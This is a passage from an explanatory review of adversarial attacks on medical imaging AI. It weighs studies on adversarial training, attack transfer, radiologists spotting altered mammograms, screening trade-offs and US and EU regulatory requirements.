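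Han and colleagues measured diagnostic performance mainly by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. With a single set of normalisation layers, adversarial training clearly lowered AUC on the knee and lung images and had a smaller effect on the X-rays. With two sets, they found no significant difference between adversarial and ordinary training in AUC, sensitivity (the share of diseased cases found) or specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly identified).

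That doesn't prove the models were equally good. The CheXpert test set had only 202 X-rays, and Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001. If 40 of those X-rays showed a particular condition and a model found 80% of them, the standard error of that figure would be about six percentage points, so the test could easily miss a loss of sensitivity that would matter to patients.

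A larger test used 22,433 X-rays from another institution. The model with two sets of layers performed almost as well as the ordinary one, though it was slightly worse at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue. Because these images had not been attacked, the result is evidence about moving a model to another hospital, not about robustness to new attacks.

Han and colleagues tested robustness with PGD, the same attack they used in training. They varied its strength but tested no other method or kind of attack. The adversarially trained model lost only a little performance under PGD, while very small changes to the images misled the ordinary model.

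Having two sets of layers also creates a practical problem, because a hospital's software would have to choose between them without knowing whether someone had altered the image. In Han and colleagues' analysis, the clean-image layers preserve diagnostic accuracy and the attacked-image layers provide the robustness. Always using the clean-image layers might therefore lose some of the protection, and always using the others might lose some of the accuracy.

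Adversarial training also improved radiologists' ratings of maps showing which pixels most affected each model's output. Six radiologists rated the maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). On X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 for the ordinary model, and 2.20 and 2.69 for the adversarially trained models with one and two sets of layers, respectively. Better maps might help a doctor notice when a model is relying on the wrong part of an image, but the study did not test whether they improve diagnosis.

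### Smaller and larger networks

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, asked whether hospitals need the large networks that developers often use. They compared a simple five-layer network with four sizes of ResNet, a common network design, on chest X-rays, close-up photographs of skin, and retinal optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans.

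Without adversarial training, the smallest network was by far the most robust. On chest X-rays, it kept 88.4% accuracy under a PGD attack that left ResNet-50 with 0.8%, although both scored about 97% on clean images. FGSM gave similar results. Both attacks use the model's gradients, so these results can't rule out gradient masking in the small network.

The researchers then adversarially trained the four ResNets and tested them with PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on clean images and then under attack. The maximum attack size differed between the three image types, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

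| Images | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 94.0 / 82.1 | 88.3 / 74.1 | 84.9 / 73.0 | 89.9 / 61.1 |
| Skin | 88.1 / 82.4 | 89.6 / 74.5 | 88.0 / 80.0 | 89.6 / 74.9 |
| Retina | 78.1 / 47.3 | 71.0 / 62.6 | 62.8 / 57.1 | 88.7 / 68.0 |

Adversarial training made every network more robust against PGD attacks. The smallest ResNet was the most robust on X-rays and skin images, and the largest was the most robust on retinal scans. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the network with the best clean accuracy after adversarial training will probably also be the most robust, and that among networks with similar clean accuracy, the simplest is likely to be the most robust.

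The differences between sizes may be partly due to chance. Before adversarial training, some scores under PGD had a standard deviation of more than 10 points, and the scores after training have no measure of spread.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean X-rays by 3.4 to 12.5 points, depending on the network. The losses on skin and retinal images are less certain, because the paper gives the same four average clean scores for the ordinary ResNets on both, which looks like a copying error. Even so, the hardened accuracy of 62.8% on clean retinal scans is far below the score of about 95% for undefended networks. The hardened models were tested only on attacks they had seen in training, so the study gives no evidence that either small or large networks generalise better to new attacks.

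### A new kind of attack on pathology slides

The most informative medical study on generalisation is *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, by Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022). They trained models to identify three subtypes of kidney cancer on microscope slides from 897 patients, and tested them on slides from 249 patients at another centre. They compared ResNet with a vision transformer and with BiT, a larger relative of ResNet trained on more data.

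Both ResNet and the transformer had an AUC of about 0.96 on clean slides. A PGD attack far too faint to see reduced ResNet's AUC to 0.429 but the transformer's only to 0.827. After adversarial training with PGD at that strength, ResNet had an AUC of 0.932 under attack and the transformer 0.906. Their AUCs on clean slides fell slightly, to 0.954 and 0.938.

The researchers also tried five other attacks on 450 small sections of the slides. Like PGD, FGSM, Square, FAB and AutoAttack make limited changes to the pixels, though Square does so without using gradients. AdvDrop instead removes fine detail, so it is a new kind of attack for a model trained on PGD. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after adversarial training. Every attack except AdvDrop used the same limit as in training, and the AdvDrop scores are from the last of three settings.

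| Attack | Relation to the training attack | ResNet | BiT | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Same method | 50.2 → 6.7 | 45.6 → 20.4 | 14.4 → 3.8 |
| FGSM | New method | 46.0 → 6.4 | 46.0 → 23.3 | 12.9 → 3.6 |
| Square | New method | 24.0 → 2.0 | 15.8 → 7.6 | 3.1 → 0.9 |
| FAB | New method | 44.4 → 6.7 | 56.4 → 39.3 | 12.0 → 3.8 |
| AutoAttack | Combination that includes PGD | 48.7 → 6.9 | 56.9 → 41.6 | 13.3 → 3.8 |
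| AdvDrop | New kind | 55.8 → 75.8 | 70.0 → 51.6 | 45.1 → 64.4 |

Training on PGD protected all three models against new methods that make the same kind of change. But it made ResNet and the transformer considerably more vulnerable to AdvDrop, and BiT less so. This resembles the conflict between types of perturbation that Tramèr and Boneh proved possible, although the study doesn't show that the same mechanism caused it.

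AdvDrop's success rate on the ordinary ResNet fell from 68.7% at the first setting to 55.8% at the last, so the setting may not be a simple measure of attack strength. At the first setting, PGD training made almost no difference to the ResNet and helped the transformer slightly. These results suggest that PGD training gave no dependable protection against the removal of detail.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommend transformers because they are robust without special training, but their results are more mixed. The adversarially trained ResNet resisted all five noise attacks in the table better than the transformer without adversarial training, but was less resistant to AdvDrop. Adversarial training also helped the transformer, reducing the success rate of PGD from 14.4% to 3.8%.

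All these attacks may have been weaker than they could have been. At a pixel limit of 0.1, about 67 times the training limit, PGD fooled the undefended ResNet on only 64% of the images. An attack with such a large limit should normally succeed almost every time against an undefended network. PGD probably made poor use of the larger limit, so the low success rates against hardened models and transformers need retesting with better-tuned attacks.

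Protection also depended on the diagnosis. In a second task, identifying two subtypes of stomach cancer, ResNet's AUC fell from 0.782 on clean slides to 0.000 under the strongest of the faint PGD attacks, which means the attack completely reversed the model's ranking. Adversarial training raised the AUC under attack to 0.595, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and lowered the clean AUC to 0.754.

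### Whether radiologists notice altered mammograms

A doctor who reads the same image could catch attacks that the model misses. Zhou and colleagues tested this with mammograms from 1,284 women. They trained a model to detect breast cancer, then used image generators to add signs of cancer to some mammograms and remove them from others.

The diagnostic model had an AUC of 0.82 on real images. It classified 363 test images correctly, but changed its answer on the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer changed the answer on 42 of 44 images, and adding them did so on 209 of 319. In one sense, the model was often right about what the altered image showed, so adversarial training would be a poor remedy, though the study did not test it.

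Five breast-imaging specialists then viewed a set of images, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. Afterwards they studied 100 real mammograms beside their altered versions and repeated the test with new images.

| Reader | Experience | Altered images recognised | Real images recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 2 | 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
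| 3 | 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 4 | 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| 5 | Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

The training clearly helped only Readers 2 and 3, though Reader 2 also began to reject many more real images. The training made Reader 5 worse at recognising altered images. Years of experience did not predict who would do well.

Even the best reader would struggle if tampering were rare. If 10 of 10,000 mammograms were altered, Reader 4's initial rates would mean finding about seven of them and wrongly suspecting about 600 real ones, so only one suspicion in 85 would be right. In practice, a doctor could compare the image with earlier scans and the patient's notes, which the readers in this study did not have. But these readers were told to look for fakes, whereas a radiologist in a clinic is looking for cancer.

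### Attacks on lesions and shared models

Newer attacks target the part of the image that determines the diagnosis. *LatAtk*, by Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), changes only the lesion area and tries to preserve its texture. The researchers tested how well the attack transferred between four common networks, using more than 10,000 skin photographs and 3,662 retinal photographs.

On skin images with seven possible diagnoses, LatAtk succeeded in 43% to 86% of cases when it was designed on one network and used against another, compared with 16% to 33% for PGD. LatAtk's advantage was less consistent on retinal photographs, where PGD was already effective in many combinations. None of the target models had a defence, and the researchers left adversarial training to future work.

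In principle, ordinary adversarial training should cover an attack that changes only the lesion, because a model that can withstand any change of up to $\varepsilon$ to every pixel can also withstand changes of up to $\varepsilon$ there. The size of the change therefore matters more than its location. The LatAtk paper gives its limit as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. If it uses the same scale as Han and colleagues, both figures are above their training limit of 0.005, so their formula would give no reason to expect protection. Testing LatAtk directly on an adversarially trained model would be easy and more informative than another PGD test.

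There is some evidence that training against one type of error can reduce another. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) studied a model that judges CT settings by finding and classifying features in the scans. Training it on attacks against classification also made it better at locating features under attack, particularly when the changes were small. Adding attacks on location to the training improved this further. The trained model also resisted CW, a second attack method that searches for the smallest change that causes an error. CW was new to the model, but it makes small changes to pixels, as the training attack did.

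Segmentation models outline structures such as tumours or organs. *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) reports that adversarial training changes how much these models rely on coarse shapes and on fine detail. The paper proposes an addition to adversarial training that controls this balance, and reports better results than its baselines on three datasets.

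The distinction between coarse and fine detail also mattered in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026), which tested defences that clean up the image before it reaches the model. These partly reduced the effect of noise added near the edge of a nodule, but none significantly helped against an attack on the image's frequencies. The study did not test adversarial training. Like the AdvDrop result, its findings suggest that robustness tests in medical imaging should include changes to image frequencies as well as added noise.

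Foundation models add a different risk. Developers train one large model on, for example, millions of pathology slides, then build many diagnostic tools on the features it extracts. A successful attack on the shared model could affect several of these tools, including tools from different companies. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, from 2026, points out that most of these models use transformers, and that attackers can exploit how a transformer relates distant parts of an image. The transformer that was robust in the kidney-cancer study may therefore not be robust against attacks designed for transformers.

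Many of these studies still test too narrow a range of attacks. In *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024) reviewed earlier medical work and found that most studies used FGSM or PGD. They also observed that a single defence usually does not work against more than one type of attack. They tested their own defence, a network that removes noise from chest X-rays, against only those two attacks.

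### Small collections and rare diseases

Medical datasets are often small because patient privacy limits access and specialists have to label the images. This is a particular problem for adversarial training, which can need far more examples than ordinary training. When Han and colleagues reduced their X-ray collection to 1% and 10% of its size, the model with two sets of normalisation layers did worse on most diseases, and its performance kept improving as they added data. The model with one set did no better on some diseases with the full collection than with a tenth of it.

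Only 2.4% of the images in the large CheXpert collection showed pneumonia, and adversarially trained models were less accurate and less stable at recognising it than ordinary models. Han and colleagues think the shortage of examples may be the reason. At that rate, the 1% sample of 1,910 X-rays would contain about 46 cases. Generating several attacks on each would vary the noise, but the model would still learn the disease from the same 46 X-rays.

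Small test sets make the results uncertain as well. Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, studied adversarial training against an attack that, like AdvDrop, removes fine detail. They call the results encouraging, but one of their datasets had 280 training images and 60 test images, divided among four categories. A single test image changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. If a category has 15 test images, one more error lowers its sensitivity by almost seven points.

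An average score can also hide a failure to detect a rare disease. If 2% of images show the disease, a model that misses every case can still be 98% accurate. Evaluations of hardened models therefore need to report sensitivity separately for each important finding, with enough cases for a reliable estimate.

### A small loss of sensitivity in screening

In screening, almost all images are clean and most patients are healthy. If $N$ people attend, a share $p$ has the disease and sensitivity falls by $\Delta s$, the expected number of extra missed cases is

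$$N\,p\,\Delta s$$

Suppose 50 of 10,000 patients have cancer and adversarial training lowers sensitivity from 90% to 87%. The model then misses an average of 6.5 cancers instead of 5. If specificity also falls by three points, about 300 more healthy people receive a false alarm. For a condition that affects 240 of the 10,000, the same loss of sensitivity causes about seven more missed cases.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose training also raises sensitivity on attacked images from 10% to 80%. It then prevents 70 misses for every 100 diseased patients whose images are attacked, and causes three extra misses for every 100 whose images are not. Training therefore reduces total misses only if attackers alter more than about 4% of diseased patients' images. That rate would be extraordinary for a screening programme, though perhaps not for a few dishonest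 clinics that submit images to an insurer.

The case for adversarial training is stronger if it does not meaningfully reduce sensitivity, as Han and colleagues hoped to show with their two sets of layers. A radiologist who reads every image could also catch some errors in both directions. Otherwise, a hospital may benefit more from controlling access to its files and checking signatures, since neither makes the model worse at diagnosis.

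### What American and European rules ask for

Manufacturers of internet-connected medical devices in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance also recommends that they analyse likely threats and submit the results of security tests. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software lists threats that include "model evasion", in which someone alters an input to make a model misclassify it.

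FDA guidance makes non-binding recommendations and lets manufacturers choose suitable protections. Neither document requires adversarial training or sets a minimum score on attacked images. UN Regulation 155 also sets no minimum score for the object detectors in cars.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which will be binding, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Manufacturers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. The article deals with errors and faults separately from attempts by outsiders to exploit a system. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks, including adversarial examples.

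Han and colleagues' test on 22,433 X-rays from another institution would be relevant to the requirements on accuracy and ordinary robustness, but would not show resistance to attack. A PGD test on a model trained with PGD would provide some initial evidence for the cybersecurity requirement. Given the AdvDrop result, an assessor would have good reason to ask also for tests with other kinds of attack and for evidence of how the hospital protects its image files.

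Manufacturers have more time to prepare than the Act originally gave them. The EU's Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026) and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already need independent safety assessment under EU law, including most diagnostic imaging software.
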